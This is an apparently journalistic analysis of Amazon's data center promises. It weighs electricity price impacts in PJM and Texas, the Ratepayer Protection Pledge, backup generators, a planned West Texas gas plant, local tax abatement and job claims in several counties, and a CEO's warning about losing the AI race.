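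If new data centers tighten supply in a capacity market with 100,000 megawatts of existing demand, and the price rises by $100 per megawatt-day, existing customers pay $10 million more every day, or $3.65 billion a year. Most of that money goes to the owners of power plants that were already running. Everyone's bill goes up even if the data centers paid for every wire and substation they needed, and for their own capacity at the new price, so that by ordinary accounting nobody subsidized them.

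High prices should eventually attract new power plants, which would bring prices back down, but plants take years to build. A data center can avoid most of the problem if it adds enough new generation in the same region by the time it opens. Buying the output of an existing plant doesn't have the same effect, because other customers then have to replace that power.

### Garman's explanation and the monitor's figures

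Garman called it a myth that data center providers are "responsible for driving up all the energy rates", and described the idea as "misleading and convenient scapegoating". The word "all" makes the claim easy to refute. He blamed an old grid that had not expanded before demand arrived, and said about 70% of power lines are more than 25 years old. He also said that among states with many data centers, costs have fallen in Indiana and Mississippi and risen in Illinois and New York.

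An old grid is part of the explanation, but the comparison between states doesn't show much about how data centers affect rates. Fuel prices, storms and regulators' decisions also affect a state's rates, so rates can fall even if data centers add to them, or rise for unrelated reasons. Northern Illinois is also part of PJM, the largest US grid, where there is much better evidence about the cause.

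PJM serves 13 states, including Virginia, and the District of Columbia. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) attributed a one-year jump in PJM's wholesale prices to "rampant demand from data centers". That article and E&E News' *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices* (2026) were both based on a report by Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets.

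Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) reports that the total cost of wholesale power rose by $58.75 per megawatt-hour, or 76%, between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Energy accounted for $42.90 of the increase and capacity for $14.21. The monitor blamed forecast data center demand for uncompetitive results in the capacity auctions, but did not attribute the whole increase to data centers. Fuel and similar costs made up 42% of the rise in energy prices, in a quarter that included a severe winter storm.

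By July, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) had attributed $11.11 per megawatt-hour of the wholesale power price to data centers' effect on the capacity market. The report put the total price at $114.50 for the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Data centers' $11.11 explains at most 29% of that increase, since some of it may already have been in the 2025 price. But the figure leaves out any effect on energy prices or transmission, as Utility Dive (2026) pointed out about a later version, so the full share is probably larger.

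A home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 a month if its supplier passed on the full cost. Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion of the capacity charges from PJM's last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centers. Garman is right that data centers did not cause the whole price rise, but the cost they added is not a myth.

Much of this money is for data centers that don't exist yet. In January, the monitor estimated that forecasts of speculative data centers had raised capacity prices by 61%, compared with 4% for existing and committed ones, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026). PJM buys capacity years ahead, so an inflated forecast costs customers money even if nobody builds the projects. Amazon's promise covers its own facilities, but not costs caused by a utility's guess about how many more will follow, or by a project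 counted in two places because its developer was still choosing between them.

The monitor's figures cover all companies together, so they don't show how much of the cost is Amazon's. The monitor wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction, where the companies would bid against one another and households wouldn't pay the resulting price. Amazon's position on that proposal would be a good test of how far its promise extends.

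### What the studies found, and who paid for them

Studies of how data centers affect electricity bills appear to contradict each other because they cover different prices and years. It also helps to know who funded each study, though that doesn't settle which is right.

Amazon paid the consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) to study its data centers in the territories of four utilities, in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. E3 compared what each facility paid with the extra cost of serving it, and found an average surplus of $3.4 million that the utility could use to lower other customers' rates. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result. That report was also written by E3 staff, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for it and reviewed it before publication.

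The method suits shared fixed costs but is weaker on market prices, because it covers one facility at a time. A hundred data centers can change the price a lot in a market the size of PJM, even though a single one may hardly affect it. Power Magazine notes that critics make a similar point about regional transmission and new power plants.

Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. Their own analysis still attributed about half of the jump in PJM's capacity price between the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 auctions to load growth, mainly from data centers, and the rest to power plant retirements and changes to the market's rules. Attributing that much to load growth is a significant concession for an industry-funded report. They also mention a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in electricity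 rates after the first data center arrived in a county.

Critics have focused more on how regulators divide costs. In 2025, Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard argued that confidential contracts and outdated formulas can make the public pay for tech companies' power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated the same year that connecting data centers had cost PJM customers more than $4 billion. Beer and colleagues reply that regulators review the contracts and have tools to prevent costs from shifting to other customers, including at least 38 new tariffs for large customers since 2018. But 30 of those tariffs date from 2025 or 2026, and the E3 team admits that many of the tools remain untested at scale.

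The best case for Amazon comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), which estimated that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered average residential electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024, mainly by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Two of the three authors work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its money from utilities.

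Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies may choose places where power is already cheap. The three economists therefore used the government's 1947 interstate highway plan. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow interstates, and data centers follow the cables, so the plan helps predict where companies built data centers, for reasons that should be unrelated to electricity prices. The result depends heavily on this method. Simpler comparisons within states gave an effect close to zero, and the estimate for 2019 to 2024 was half as large. If states with more planned highway also had cheaper power for some other reason, the result would be too favorable.

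The data also end in 2024, before most of PJM's recent capacity price increases reached customers. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) similarly found that growing demand had historically coincided with lower state-level prices, but cited PJM as a sign that this may not last.

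*Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), estimates that data centers have already raised wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6% on average nationwide. By 2028 the increase could be about 20% with moderate construction and 50% if companies build everything they have proposed and use it heavily. The estimate of past effects assumes no change in the set of power plants, so it leaves out any new plants that the added demand might bring.

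The most useful study for Texas is *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a federal energy laboratory. It models what would happen if all 371 data center projects announced in Texas, totaling 38.9 gigawatts, were running by 2030.

| Case modeled by Zhou and colleagues | Rise in household cost per kilowatt-hour | For a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month |
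|---|---|---|
| New gas plants only at existing plant sites | 1.64 cents | $16.40 |
| Same, but data centers don't share transmission charges | 1.87 cents | $18.70 |
| New gas plants allowed beside the data centers | 0.92 cents | $9.20 |

These figures cover May to October and use 2023 weather. Using weather from other years gave between 1.28 and 2.26 cents. Companies will probably not build everything they have announced, but a quarter of the announced demand was enough to produce about 60% of the rise from wholesale prices.

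In the main case, 68% of the increase came through wholesale prices and 32% through transmission charges. So even if data centers paid for every new transmission line, most of the increase would remain. Getting new power plants built in the right places would do more for Texas households than changing who pays for power lines, although Amazon emphasizes paying for the lines.

These findings are fairly consistent. A data center can lower other people's rates where a region has spare power plants and lines, as much of the country did before 2025, but it raises them where supply is short. Before asking for Amazon's studies, a county official should ask the utility how much spare capacity it expects to have in the year the data center opens.

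### The White House pledge

President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in his 2026 State of the Union address, and seven companies signed it on 4 March: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), they agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation and to pay for all the infrastructure that delivers their power. MeriTalk reported that they also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states and to pay even if they don't use the power.

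The pledge is stronger on market prices than Amazon's Commitment. It calls for enough generation to meet all of a company's needs, and for that generation to be "new or otherwise additive", as quoted by the American Public Power Association. If a company adds as much supply as demand, in the same place and at the same time, its demand should do little to raise prices.

Amazon's planned campus in Somervell County, Texas, will test this promise because it is due to draw power directly from a nuclear plant that already serves the state. Unless Amazon or the plant's owner, Vistra, adds an equivalent amount of new generation, other Texans will have less power to share. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that such arrangements could tighten supply, though they treat this mainly as a problem for market rules. Residents can ask which new plant will replace the nuclear power and when it will open.

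Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes the pledge as a non-regulatory agreement, so a household can't use it to dispute a bill. On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have put part of the pledge into law by setting a federal standard for utilities to recover the full cost of grid upgrades from large data centers. The Senate blocked the bill on 30 September, when 57 senators voted to take it up, three short of the 60 needed. Garman's post appeared two days later and didn't mention the vote. Inside the Suits found no record of Amazon's position on the bill, and reporters should ask the company for it.

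### Texas, Indiana and Microsoft

Amazon (2026) summarizes its June 2026 letter to Governor Greg Abbott of Texas as saying that data centers should "fully pay for their own energy infrastructure costs". This covers wires and equipment, not the price of electricity itself. Texas has no capacity market, so tight supply raises energy prices instead, and these accounted for most of the increase that Zhou and colleagues found. Amazon could therefore keep its word to Abbott completely while Texans paid more for power. The letter also mentions investment in grid upgrades, which would help if they relieve the congested lines that keep cheap power from reaching customers.

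Amazon's agreement with the Northern Indiana utility NIPSCO is much better, at least as the two companies describe it. Amazon plans to spend $15 billion on data centers there, which will need 2.4 gigawatts. Under the agreement, which runs through a new NIPSCO subsidiary, Amazon pays fees to use existing power lines and covers the cost of any new plants, lines or equipment. The project will add up to 3 gigawatts of generation, more than Amazon needs, so it could protect other customers from both kinds of cost.

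NIPSCO's president said the agreement represents about $1 billion in savings for existing customers over 15 years. That averages about $67 million a year, or around $11 a month for each of NIPSCO's roughly half a million electric customers, counting homes and businesses together. The figure is the utility's own forecast, and NIPSCO can only measure savings against its estimate of what customers would otherwise have paid, so it could report the full $1 billion even if bills rose every year. A credit shown as a separate line on the bill would be much easier to check.

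A power plant can run for 30 years or more, so Amazon's payments may stop after year 15, long before the plant has paid for itself. Customers should also ask whether Amazon, the subsidiary's investors or NIPSCO's other customers would bear the remaining cost, which the contract should show.

In January 2026, nine months before Amazon's Commitment, Microsoft pledged to pay the full cost of powering its data centers. Like Amazon's Commitment, the pledge leaves open whether that cost is only what the utility spends to serve the company or also includes what other customers pay when the market price rises. A county comparing the two companies would need to ask each for its definition.

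Amazon and Microsoft have started to side with consumers in some disputes with utilities over who should pay, according to The Information's *Why Amazon and Microsoft Are Taking Communities’ Side Against Utilities*. That could help households, since few can afford expert witnesses. But a large customer may also join a rate case to lower its own rate. The company's written testimony will show which rates it argued for, including in the five states where Amazon says it has taken part in rate cases.

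### Where to check who pays

A utility normally files its rate or special contract for a large data center with the state utility commission, so the commission's website is a better place to start than Amazon's.

| Cost | Does Amazon's promise cover it? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Substations and lines that serve only the data center | Yes | The contract or special rate |
| Shared transmission lines | Yes in principle, but a regional formula may charge others | Testimony about how the utility divides transmission costs |
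| A power plant built for demand that never arrives | Only as far as the contract goes | Minimum payment, contract length, exit fee and collateral |
| Higher capacity and energy prices | Not clearly | Auction results and the market monitor's reports |
| Capacity bought for other companies' unbuilt sites | No | The utility's demand forecast |

Parts of the contract may be confidential, but the state's consumer advocate can often see them, so residents can ask the advocate whether Amazon's payments cover the full cost. Residents can also ask when the utility last updated the formula that divides costs between households and large customers, because a formula based on demand from five years ago can leave households paying for growth they didn't cause.

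### Backup generators

A data center can leave electricity bills unchanged and still run on polluting power. The pollution closest to people's homes usually comes from the rows of diesel generators that data centers keep in case the grid fails. Amazon promises that generators at new sites will meet Tier 4, the US Environmental Protection Agency's strictest emission standard for these engines.

This promise is worthwhile because federal rules generally let emergency generators meet an older standard. For the largest engines, Tier 4 allows about a tenth as much nitrogen oxide, which contributes to smog. It also cuts soot but does little to reduce carbon dioxide. The pollution controls work poorly until the exhaust gets hot, so a short monthly test may be dirtier than you would expect from the standard.

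People who live near an existing campus may see no change, since the promise applies to new sites. Amazon should say whether a new building on an old campus counts as a new site. The state air permit for each project lists the generators and their tier, so this promise is one of the easiest parts of the Commitment to check.

Amazon also says its generators are idle, meaning switched off, 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is just under nine hours a year for each engine, or about 1,750 engine-hours a year on a campus with 200 generators. Operators can spread out their tests, but in a power cut all 200 may start together, and neighbors would be exposed to a year's worth of exhaust in a day.

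The percentage also depends on how reliable the grid is. Entergy, a utility in Mississippi, warned Amazon that it would have to start taking its data centers off the grid at peak times, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*, which cited two people with knowledge of the matter. If diesel generators filled in for 50 hours a year, they would still be idle 99.4% of the time. That percentage is only slightly lower, but the generators would run nearly six times as much. Batteries could fill in without the exhaust. Residents would learn more by asking how many hours the generators run and the maximum the permit allows.

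### The gas plant in West Texas

The difference between what a permit allows and what happens matters even more for a large gas plant planned in the Pecos area of West Texas. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s new 7.65GW Texas AI data center power plant* links the plant to Amazon and reports that it would have 35 turbines and be authorized to emit 33 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. It could become the largest source of carbon dioxide in the country.

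Regulators usually base a permit's emissions limit on the most a plant could emit, so that the plant stays within the rules even in its busiest year. At full power all year, 7.65 gigawatts of turbines would produce about 67 billion kilowatt-hours. At that output, 33 million tons works out to about half a ton per thousand kilowatt-hours, a normal rate for gas turbines. The limit therefore seems to be based on the plant running at or near full power almost all the time.

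The plant probably won't emit the full 33 million tons a year that its permit allows. A plant that serves data centers needs spare turbines for repairs and breakdowns, and developers often build projects this large in stages. At half its maximum output, the plant would emit around 16.5 million tons a year. Anyone who quotes the 33 million figure should call it the permitted amount, and dismissing it requires an estimate of how much the plant is likely to run.

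Even at half power, the plant would be a huge source of pollution. Amazon's water and efficiency figures suggest that all its data centers together used about 89 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025. At full power, the plant would generate about three-quarters of that amount in a year.

The plant also shows how Amazon's promises can conflict. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, allowing gas plants beside data centers cut the increase in Texas household costs by 44%. A company that wants to protect its neighbors' bills therefore has a good reason to build its own gas plant, but doing so makes it harder to reduce its emissions. Solar panels with enough batteries, or new nuclear reactors, could in principle serve both goals, but they may cost more or take longer to build.

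Reporters should find out who holds the permit, who will own the turbines and who has agreed to buy the power. If another company owns the plant, Amazon can list the emissions as coming from purchased electricity instead of from its own operations. The amount emitted is the same either way, and Amazon's annual figures should include it.

### Carbon-free energy

Amazon answers concerns about emissions mainly by pointing to how much clean power it buys. It counts more than 700 carbon-free energy projects with a total capacity of 42 gigawatts. S&P Global (2026) tracked about 35 gigawatts of large solar and wind farms in that portfolio, which supports most of Amazon's total. S&P Global also estimated that Amazon was running more than 7.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in data centers it built itself.

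Amazon has far less than six times the clean power it needs, because capacity is the most a solar or wind farm can produce at any moment, not what it usually produces. Utility Dive reported that in PJM in the first half of 2026, solar farms averaged 21% of their capacity and wind farms 34%. At those rates, 42 gigawatts of capacity would produce an average of 9 to 14 gigawatts if every project were operating. Amazon's data centers seem to have drawn about 10 gigawatts on average in 2025, so its claim to match its electricity use over a whole year is plausible, but it wouldn't have much power to spare.

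About 60% of the solar and wind capacity that S&P Global tracked is in the United States, and around 35% of that is in Texas. This helps Amazon's case in Texas, because the clean power at least feeds the same state grid that serves many of its customers. Nuclear power, which runs around the clock, counts as "carbon-free" but not as "renewable", so a percentage for one is not comparable with a percentage for the other.

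The West Texas plant would make annual matching much harder. Amazon would need about 22 gigawatts of new wind farms, running at 34% of capacity, to match the plant's full output. That is equal to more than half of its current portfolio. Even with that matching, the plant could emit up to 33 million tons a year.

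## Claims about local taxes and jobs

Counties usually accept a data center's noise, exhaust and power demand for the tax revenue, which can be very large for a small rural county. But Amazon gets its biggest figures by adding up decades of payments and comparing a finished campus with the land's earlier use, which exaggerates what a county gains by approving one.

| Place | Amazon's claim | What Amazon compares it with |
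|---|---|---|
| St. Joseph County, Indiana | Over $3 billion in taxes | $1.2 million from the earlier land use |
| Montgomery County, Missouri | Over $1.8 billion in 25 years | About $200,000 |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | $5,800 a year saved by the average homeowner | The tax rate the county would need without data centers |

A resident can check a claim like these in four steps:

1. Find out how many years it covers, and divide to get a yearly sum.
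2. Ask whether the company has already subtracted its tax abatements. If not, subtract them, and count any state sales-tax exemption as a separate public cost.
3. Ask what the forecast assumes about computers, which lose taxable value quickly.
4. Compare the result with what would probably have happened on the land otherwise, which may be a factory or another company's data center.

### Montgomery County, Missouri

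Amazon's $1.8 billion comes to about $72 million a year but is the top of a very wide range. Gray's *Billion-dollar tax break for Amazon?* reported the figures from the forecast, which was prepared by the county's law firm, Gilmore Bell.

| Over 25 years | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on land and buildings | $327 million | $1,554 million |
| Payments in place of equipment tax | $75 million | $309 million |
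| Total that Amazon pays | $402 million | $1,863 million |
| Average per year | $16 million | $75 million |
| Equipment tax that the county gives up | $244 million | $982 million |

The county will get the larger amount only if Amazon builds all 17 planned buildings. When Amazon announced the campus, it predicted "hundreds of millions of dollars" in new tax revenue, which is much closer to the low end. Even the low end would support Amazon's case, because it is large compared with the annual budgets of the county (about $11 million) and the local school district ($16 million).

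These totals already exclude the abated tax, so subtracting it again would count it twice. Without the abatement, Amazon would owe about $2.8 billion on the full campus, so it is paying roughly 65% of the normal bill. The abatement applies only to equipment, and Amazon pays full tax on its real estate.

Much of the equipment money also comes late. Amazon pays $3 million a year from 2028 to 2032, then 5% of the normal equipment tax until 2042 and 25% from then until 2052, according to ABC 17 News' *Montgomery County Commission approves framework for Amazon tax incentives* (2025).

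That schedule is hard to reconcile with the forecast. Amazon's payments at the high end equal about 24% of the full equipment tax, but the scheduled rates would produce that share only if roughly 90% of the tax came due in the last ten years. This discrepancy may be partly due to the ambulance and fire districts, which opted out of the abatement and will receive their full share, as The Missouri Times reported. The county could resolve the question by publishing the forecast year by year.

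The $200,000 comparison is accurate but not very useful. According to the magazine Site Selection, it is 25 times the roughly $8,000 a year that the land had been generating. But the county was already trying to attract industry and had prepared a site there with help from a $5 million federal grant, KRCU Public Radio (2026) reported. The land was therefore unlikely to stay farmland for 25 years.

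Google's deal in the same county is a better comparison. ABC 17 News reported that Google would pay 30% of the normal equipment tax for 25 years, plus $5 million a year in community payments. From 2033 to 2042, Google's tax rate on equipment would be six times Amazon's. Amazon came first and may have made the county more attractive to Google, but the difference suggests the county could have asked Amazon for more.

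### St. Joseph County, Indiana

Amazon's figure of $3 billion is harder to explain because it exceeds the taxes county officials expected even without abatements. When the county approved the incentives in August 2024, its economic development director, Bill Schalliol, said Amazon would pay more than $722 million in taxes over 35 years and save about $1.9 billion, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. Without the abatements, Amazon's tax bill would therefore be about $2.6 billion.

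Amazon's figure may be higher because the campus has grown, or because the company is counting more years, state taxes, its $143 million agreement to fund local projects, or taxes that the county has waived. Over 35 years, $3 billion would average about $86 million a year, while Schalliol's estimate averages about $21 million. Data Center Dynamics reported that county commissioner Carl Baxmeyer also expected a little over $20 million a year, which he put at slightly less than a quarter of the county's budget.

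The county halved the property tax on the data center buildings for ten years and waived 85% of the tax on the equipment. *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers* (Gerber, 2026) reports that these abatements cost the county $38 million in the first half of 2026. If the second half is similar, the county will give up $76 million in 2026, more than three times what officials expected Amazon to pay in an average year.

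That money is lost only if Amazon would have come without the abatements. Councilman Randy Figg, who voted for them, told Gerber that economic development officials had indicated Amazon would walk away otherwise. He now doubts it and regrets his vote. Amy Drake, who voted no, pointed out at the time that Amazon already had eight building permits and was putting up structures. This is good evidence that Amazon would have built something there, though not that it would have built everything. The county expected construction to take as long as 20 to 30 years, ABC57 reported, so Amazon could have put later buildings elsewhere.

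Farmland is a poor comparison here too. If Amazon's $1.2 million figure covers 35 years, it is about $34,000 a year, or $39 for each of the 870 acres, which is a plausible tax on cropland. But the campus is in an industrial park next to a General Motors battery plant, so another factory might well have wanted the site.

In October 2026 the city of Kokomo, Indiana, announced a 476-acre data center campus for the developer Digital Realty with no local abatement. The city expects $44 million to $55 million a year in property tax once the campus is complete in 2033, Gerber reported. That is at least $92,000 an acre, compared with about $24,000 in St. Joseph County by Schalliol's estimate. The comparison is approximate because tax rates differ and Kokomo's figure is for a finished campus, while Schalliol's is a 35-year average. Kokomo also negotiated in a better market for local governments. Justin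 Ross, an economist at Indiana University, told Gerber that many local officials hadn't understood their bargaining power when the first data centers arrived.

Indiana Governor Mike Braun now opposes local tax abatements for data centers, although he supports building them. An Indianapolis developer dropped its request for $113 million in tax breaks days before a council vote, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *East-side data center withdraws $113M tax-abatement request* (2026).

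### How equipment loses taxable value

A 35-year forecast also has to assume how often Amazon will replace its computers, because their taxable value falls as they age. In the same county, the City of South Bend's *Personal Property Tax Abatement Schedule* (2024) for another technology company gives equipment that cost $30 million a taxable value of $16.8 million in its second year and $4.5 million in its seventh. With an 85% exemption like Amazon's, the county would tax $675,000 in that seventh year.

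Data centers typically replace their equipment every five to seven years, which restores the taxable value, according to the Northern Virginia Technology Council's *The Impact of Data Centers on Virginia's State and Local Economies* (2026). Amazon would therefore have to replace its equipment about five to seven times in 35 years to keep tax revenue up. Officials should ask how the forecast would change if Amazon waited ten years between purchases or if the new machines cost less.

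### The Loudoun County homeowner

The $5,800 saving for Loudoun homeowners comes from the same Virginia report, which the consulting firm Mangum Economics wrote for the council, an industry group. Mangum estimated that without data centers, Loudoun would have needed a 2024 property tax rate of $1.537 per $100 of value, instead of $0.805, to make up the lost revenue. The difference is roughly $5,800 on a house worth about $790,000.

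The report's sponsors included the utility Dominion Energy, the data center company CloudHQ and Loudoun County's economic development office, according to the Northern Virginia Technology Council (2026). All three benefit from data center growth, but the tax rates are simple enough that readers can judge the method.

The main weakness of Mangum's calculation is its picture of Loudoun County without data centers. Mangum assumes that the county would spend the same amount, that no other taxpayer would use the land, and that the real estate tax would make up all the lost revenue. Without data centers, the county would probably have spent less, and some of the land would have held offices or warehouses that also paid tax.

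Loudoun's actual tax rate fell from $1.145 in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, Columbia Gorge News reported. On the same $790,000 house, that drop saves about $2,700 a year, less than half of Amazon's $5,800 figure. The drop is also an imperfect measure of what data centers save homeowners, because rising home values let a county cut its rate and Loudoun already had many data centers in 2016. Homeowners have almost certainly saved a lot, but Amazon's figure is an estimate from one scenario.

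The $5,800 saving also comes from all data center companies in Loudoun, not just Amazon. Amazon says AWS paid $542.9 million in property taxes and fees across Virginia in 2024, equal to about 41% of the property tax all data centers paid in Northern Virginia. If its share in Loudoun was similar, Amazon accounted for about $2,400 of the saving.

Other counties shouldn't expect savings on this scale. Mangum's own estimates are much lower for two of Loudoun's neighbors in the region.

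| County | Tax rate per $100 in 2024 | Estimated rate without data centers | Difference on a $500,000 house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun | $0.805 | $1.537 | $3,660 a year |
| Prince William | $0.906 | $1.169 | $1,315 a year |
| Culpeper | $0.430 | $0.577 | $735 a year |

Loudoun has also become dependent on the industry. The Minnesota House of Representatives' *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?* reports that data centers paid Loudoun $733 million in 2024, a third of its property tax revenue. If the companies cut back on new computers for a few years, the county would have to raise taxes or reduce services.

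### Why Ohio collects so little

A large investment can bring in little local tax revenue. In Ohio, AWS invested $19.7 billion starting in 2015 and paid $9.2 million in property taxes and fees in 2024. Amazon's figures for other places show that such a low payment relative to investment is unusual.

| Place | Total invested | Property taxes and fees, 2024 | Paid per $1,000 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
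| Virginia | $91.5 billion | $542.9 million | $5.93 |
| Northern California | $5.7 billion | $20.6 million | $3.61 |
| Eastern Oregon | $39.2 billion | $54.2 million, including other payments | $1.38 |
| Ohio | $19.7 billion | $9.2 million | $0.47 |

The investment totals may include computers that Amazon has since scrapped, so the ratios are rough. Still, Virginia's is almost 13 times Ohio's.

Much of the difference comes from state law. Ohio phased out its property tax on most business equipment in the 2000s, so a county near Columbus can tax only a data center's land and buildings, while Loudoun also taxes the servers. Real estate makes up about 35% of the investment in the first phase of Google's Missouri project, according to KBIA's *Montgomery County approves a tax incentive package for Google data center* (2026). If Amazon's Ohio sites are similar, they include about $7 billion of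 real estate, taxed at around 0.13%. At that rate, the owner of a $300,000 house would pay about $400 a year, far less than Ohio homeowners usually do.

Such a low rate suggests large tax abatements on the buildings, although some buildings may have been unfinished in 2024. Neither Amazon's announcement nor the City of New Albany's *City Celebrates Amazon Partnership, Commitment* gives the terms of the abatements. The latter reports $3.1 million in taxes and fees for Licking County and $6.2 billion invested. Residents can ask their city or county for its Community Reinvestment Area agreements, which can exempt new buildings in Ohio from property tax for up to 15 years. An agreement's expiry date matters as much as the percentage it exempts, because Ohio's revenue could rise sharply once Amazon starts paying the full rate.

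### What states give up

Local tax figures also leave out state sales tax, which many states waive on data center equipment. Virginia's legislative auditor, JLARC, found in 2025 that the state got back about 48 cents in other revenue for every dollar it exempted, according to GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a university policy brief. Washington Examiner's *Data centers* reported that the exemption was worth $1.9 billion in 2025, so at JLARC's rate the state lost about $1 billion. Loudoun collects the property tax on its data centers, but people across Virginia share the cost of the exemption, including those in counties with no data centers.

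Indiana has waived $825 million in state sales and use taxes for data centers since 2019, but state officials can't yet say whether the industry brings in more than it costs, according to *Indiana report details $825 million in data center tax breaks* (Smith and Bonilla Muñiz, 2026). After seven years, the state should be able to answer that question. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies, told Gray that data centers were "the most subsidized industry I have ever seen".

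The industry replies that it pays a lot of tax even with the exemption. The Northern Virginia Technology Council credits data centers and the business they generate with more than $1.5 billion a year in Virginia state revenue. About $929 million of that is estimated sales tax on purchases that didn't qualify for the exemption. The estimate relies on Mangum's assumption that such purchases made up more than half of all data center equipment bought in 2024. Even if the total is right, it doesn't measure what the exemption achieves, so JLARC's figure is more useful for deciding whether to keep the exemption.

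Virginia has kept it, but in July 2026 the state began taxing data centers' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. At an estimated 19 billion kilowatt-hours a year, AWS would owe about $210 million, before any refund if the industry's total tax exceeds $600 million. A legislative committee must recommend by 15 December whether data centers should pay more, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

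### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

In Madison County, Mississippi, Amazon counts over 2,300 construction workers and plans 1,700 operations jobs. In Newton County, Georgia, it counts over 1,500 construction workers and plans 400 operations jobs. Adding the two kinds together would overstate lasting employment, because a building takes about 12 to 18 months to construct and many of the builders then leave.

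Independent figures show a similar split. Of the 74,000 jobs that JLARC linked to Virginia's data centers in 2024, about 59,000 were in construction. According to GMU CARE, a typical finished 250,000-square-foot building employs around 50 people, about half of them through contractors. For a project in Prince George's County, Maryland, a report published by the Maryland Tech Council (2025) forecast 4,807 jobs during construction and 309 afterward.

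Amazon's hiring plans for St. Joseph County look realistic. At JLARC's averages, the campus's 16 data center buildings, of about 200,000 square feet each, would employ around 640 people. Amazon plans 400 direct jobs there, with contractors adding hundreds more. Madison County's 1,700 jobs would staff about 34 typical buildings, so officials there should ask how many buildings Amazon plans and whether the total includes contractors.

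| Place | Planned investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison County, Mississippi | $10 billion (2024 figure) | 1,700 | $5.9 million |
| Warren County, Mississippi | $3 billion | 200 | $15 million |
| Richmond County, North Carolina | $10 billion | 500 | $20 million |
| Montgomery County, Missouri | $10 billion | 400 | $25 million |
| St. Joseph County, Indiana | $11 billion | 400 direct | $27.5 million |

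Madison County may look better than it should, because Amazon's investment there could have grown since 2024 along with the jobs. A data center with few workers can still pay a lot of tax, and it adds less traffic than a factory, but jobs are a weak reason to give it an abatement. In St. Joseph County, Amazon's expected savings of $1.9 billion come to $4.75 million for each direct job. WISH-TV's *Indiana official sees Amazon data center as key win for development strategy* reported that Amazon's data center jobs often pay between the high $60,000s and about $110,000. At $90,000 a year, $4.75 million would cover one salary for more than 50 years.

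The industry argues that these counts miss jobs elsewhere. Mangum estimates that for every operations job in a Virginia data center, there are 2.1 more at suppliers and at businesses where workers spend their pay. Its earlier reports put the figure at 4.1 and then 3.5. Mangum warns that its methods have changed, but it also thinks data centers have become more efficient and are buying more from other states. A rural county with few suppliers would probably gain less than Virginia does.

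Construction work can last for years where companies keep building, because crews move from one site to the next. Electricians in Northern Virginia have benefited from this, but a county with a single campus can't count on it.

The contract is a safer guide to permanent jobs than the announcement. Amazon has announced more than 400 permanent jobs in Montgomery County, but to keep its tax abatement it has to create and maintain only 150, at an average wage of about $85,000. The county should ask for a yearly headcount at the site that lists Amazon's employees and contractors separately.

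## The warning about blocked projects and the AI race

Besides local taxes and jobs, Garman gave a national reason to approve data centers. He warned that the United States could lose the AI race if enough communities refuse them. One headline valued the blocked projects at $68 billion and attributed the warning to Amazon. The figure comes from a group that tracks local opposition, and it includes projects that are only delayed. Garman is right that local approval now limits how fast companies can build. But he didn't estimate how much computing capacity moratoriums would stop, and the United States could probably keep its lead despite many of them.

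### Garman's argument

Garman's argument has four steps:

1. AI matters for the economy and national security, and the countries that lead in it will shape it and gain the most.
2. Staying ahead depends on building data centers quickly.
3. More than 100 data center moratoriums are under consideration across the country.
4. If they pass, the United States could fall behind, "potentially irreparably so".

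The first step is the easiest to accept. The second is partly right. AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power, but they also need chips, electricity and researchers. The argument is weakest between the third and fourth steps, because a hundred moratoriums could stop a large share of planned construction or almost none of it, depending on where they are and how long they last.

"Irreparably" is also hard to support. If an early lead in AI were permanent, the United States would have little to worry about, because it is already ahead. Garman's warning holds only if a lead is easy to lose and very hard to win back. That could happen if, for example, the leading country's AI became good enough to speed up its own research, because a year's delay around that time would matter more than a year's delay now. But Garman didn't make that case. The size of the U.S. lead is also disputed.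 PolitiFact rated President Trump's January 2026 claim that "We're leading China by a lot" half true.

### Where the $68 billion comes from

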